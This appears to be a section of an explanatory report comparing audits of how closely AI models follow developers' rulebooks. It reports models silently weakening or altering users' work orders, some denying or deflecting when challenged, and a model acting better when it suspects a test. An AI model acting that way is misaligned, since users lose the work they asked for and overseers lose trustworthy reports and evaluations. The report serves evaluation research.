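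Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's own rulebook. They count a rule as broken if the model fails at least one of its four prompts. GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. Both figures describe the same replies, but the share of rules broken grows with the number of prompts per rule. On Anthropic's hard constraints, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 prompts and Claude Sonnet failed three of 87.

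In this audit, a rule is a hard constraint if its text contains a word such as "must" or "shall", so the hard constraints may not be the rules OpenAI considers most important. The extracted rules also tended to lose their qualifications, which Rhodes and Singer acknowledge makes violations look more common. If the shop's apology rule lost the words "if the customer is angry", every reply to a cheerful customer without an apology would break it.

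GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the version of the *Model Spec* used in the audit, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. Rhodes and Singer therefore tested GPT-5.5, which is four months newer than the document, on half of the prompts. On the hard-constraint prompts in that half, GPT-5.5 failed 31.7% and GPT-4o failed 41.5%. The two Claude models failed 22.0% and 23.2% of the same prompts, so GPT-4o's age explains only part of its poor result.

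Changing the judge had an effect of similar size. On a sample of replies, GPT-4o's failure rate for its own hard constraints was 35.0% when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, 22.5% with a Gemini model and 42.5% with GPT-5.4. But the judges ranked the models in almost the same order. They also showed no clear sign of favouring their own company's models, which makes it a little less likely that GPT-5 Thinking got the top score in OpenAI's test because it graded itself.

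### Violations under pressure

In Rhodes and Singer's audit, GPT-4o's overall compliance score was 21.3 points lower when it was pressured than when it was asked directly. The Claude models' scores hardly changed. A test that used only direct requests would have missed most of the difference between the models.

A user can also apply pressure over several messages. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested models this way on 205 rules from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's *Model Spec*. On Anthropic's rules, the violation rate fell from 15.0% in older generations of models to 2.0% in newer ones. On OpenAI's rules, it fell from 11.7% to 3.6%.

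If each rule counts once, the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke about four and seven of their own company's rules, respectively. That difference is too small to show that either company's models follow their rules better, especially as one document may be easier to follow than the other. The improvement from older to newer models is much larger, at roughly 27 fewer broken rules for Anthropic and 16 for OpenAI, and is hard to attribute to chance.

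The 3.6% violation rate looks surprisingly low beside OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.3 Instant failed 16% of the time on everyday conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 13% of the time. The 3.6% was measured under pressure, which should make violations more common. The most likely explanation is that the two audits count different things. OpenAI counts even a slightly disappointing reply as a failure, and its rubrics cover tone and quality as well as serious breaches.

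Reported failure rates for GPT-4o vary widely. OpenAI reports that the model fails 28% of the time on the *Model Spec*, while Rhodes and Singer report failures on 36.2% of prompts and 70.7% of rules for hard constraints. These figures could all be right, because they come from different prompts, judges and selections of rules, and have different denominators. In the stress tests of the *Model Spec*, the violation rate also varied widely depending on how many graders on the panel had to agree.

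### Scores in developers' own reports

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic promises to be open about where its models' behaviour departs from its intentions, for example in system cards. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran. Anthropic's recent system cards include scores for adherence to the constitution.

*Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic scores a model's adherence to its constitution. An investigator model is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution's guidance is specific enough to differ from what any well-behaved model would do by default. It then invents situations in which the tested model has to choose between the guidance and the default behaviour. This avoids giving a model credit for behaviour it would show without the rulebook.

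The scores run from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, on 15 dimensions including honesty and the constitution's overall spirit. A score of 0 can mean either that the conversation did not involve the dimension or that the model was adequate but unremarkable. According to the same author's page on *Claude’s Constitution*, Mythos Preview averaged +1.46 for ethics, the highest of four models.

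Such an average can't be converted into a rate of violations. A model that scored +3 in half of the conversations and 0 in the rest would average +1.5. So would a model that scored +3 in three quarters of them and clearly violated the constitution in the other quarter. To show how often its model breaks a rule, a developer has to publish the distribution of the scores too.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model adheres to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did. Its overall alignment is weaker than that of the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic also reports that statements about possibly being in a test appear significantly more often in Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its adherence score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

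### Instructions changed without notice

Developers' rulebooks generally tell models to carry out lawful requests. In *I Know Better Than You* (December 2026), AlShikh tested whether models do so in ordinary office work. The study gave 15 models 145 work orders, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy, from 12 areas of business. A model could follow the order or suggest changes clearly separated from the main draft. If it weakened or altered the instruction without saying so, AlShikh counted a silent override.

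Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

These rates count incomplete runs as if the model had followed the order. Without those runs, the rates rise to 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Claude Fable 5.2, which implies that about 11 of Opus 5.5's 145 runs and 25 of Fable 5.2's were incomplete.

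The overrides were concentrated in a few areas:

| Area | The two Claude models | The other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 or 13 orders per area, so each row is based on few examples. In the other eight areas, the two Claude models' rate works out to about 20%. So 42.8% is a poor estimate for a company that uses Claude for marketing copy, and a company that drafts contracts with it might see a higher rate.

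The gap between the two Claude models and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The main doubt is about how a person or program judges whether a change weakens an instruction. If an order asks for strict payment terms and the draft adds "subject to applicable law", readers may disagree about whether that is a silent change or a routine phrase. Claude models might add more such phrases than the others, and then a stricter or more lenient reading would affect their rates most.

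AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the subject. Contrary Research lists Waseem Alshikh as co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses in competition with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is a good reason for someone without a stake in the market to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the results wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar interest when they grade their own models.

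AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of the overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of cases, the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about why the models made the changes, because models often misreport what influenced their answers, and repeated objections may produce an admission whatever the cause. Comparing the order with the draft gives better evidence that a change took place.

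Other tests with added instructions rank models differently. In *MultiVerse* (2026), agents use tools to complete tasks while following extra instructions about how to behave. The three GPT models were among the four most compliant overall. Averaged across all the models, they most often broke instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and procedure, but GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of those about clarification. An overall ranking would not show such differences between kinds of instruction.

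*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* uses EU law as the rulebook and tests agents in realistic jobs where some actions would violate it. Without special instructions, the agents complied in 31% of cases on average. When the researchers told them which jurisdiction applied and gave them the text of the law, with worked examples of the exact breaches to avoid, compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached 70%. This comparison works like a rule ablation. It shows that the text had some effect and that most of the failures had not come from ignorance of the law.

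### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can send prompts to a released model and grade the replies. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains why such tests leave large gaps in the public evidence.

Some violations are hard for the person affected to notice. A user may not realise that a model has manipulated them, and the customer of a business that uses AlShikh's models may never see the original work order. Other violations may appear only in extremely long conversations, which most tests don't include. Only the developer, or a company that runs the model, has the logs that could be used to estimate how common these cases are.

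Outsiders often can't tell which rules a developer has tested. Chan's example is the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The card covers the destruction of data, but doesn't clearly report a test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should, which the *Model Spec* also requires. When an incident becomes public, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was a rare accident or one of many.

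The cause may also lie outside the model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments after someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. An audit of the model a week earlier would not have predicted this. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures against such changes. A cryptographic signature from the hardware that runs the model could let outsiders confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one, though it might slow the model down.

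Chan recommends that developers publish a result for every behaviour in their rulebooks, or explain why they have none. Chan also recommends that they report on compliance after release, describe significant violations and how they responded, and say who is responsible for adherence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to submit their rulebooks to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories may also have to document how well their models follow the rules that bear on systemic risks, such as manipulation, but probably not how well they follow the other rules.

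More reporting would not make developers' adherence scores comparable, because two developers may test the same behaviour in different ways. Chan doubts that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence would necessarily mean anything. A low score may mean only that a behaviour is hard to train. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the reports' accuracy, and developers may withhold the most informative details, such as how they produce training data, for commercial reasons.

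Publishing adherence scores could make rulebooks worse, because a developer under pressure to report high scores could make a difficult rule vague or leave it out. Even a rewrite meant only to reduce disagreement among graders can make a rule easier to obey, as happened when He, Nadeem and colleagues reworded the rule about torture and slavery. Readers would therefore need to compare the rulebook with earlier versions before treating a higher score as better behaviour.

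Chan suggests that companies building products on these models could also publish their own rules, since they know their customers' situations better than the model's developer does. If the shop did this, a customer who received a greeting instead of an apology could at least look up which one the shop intended.
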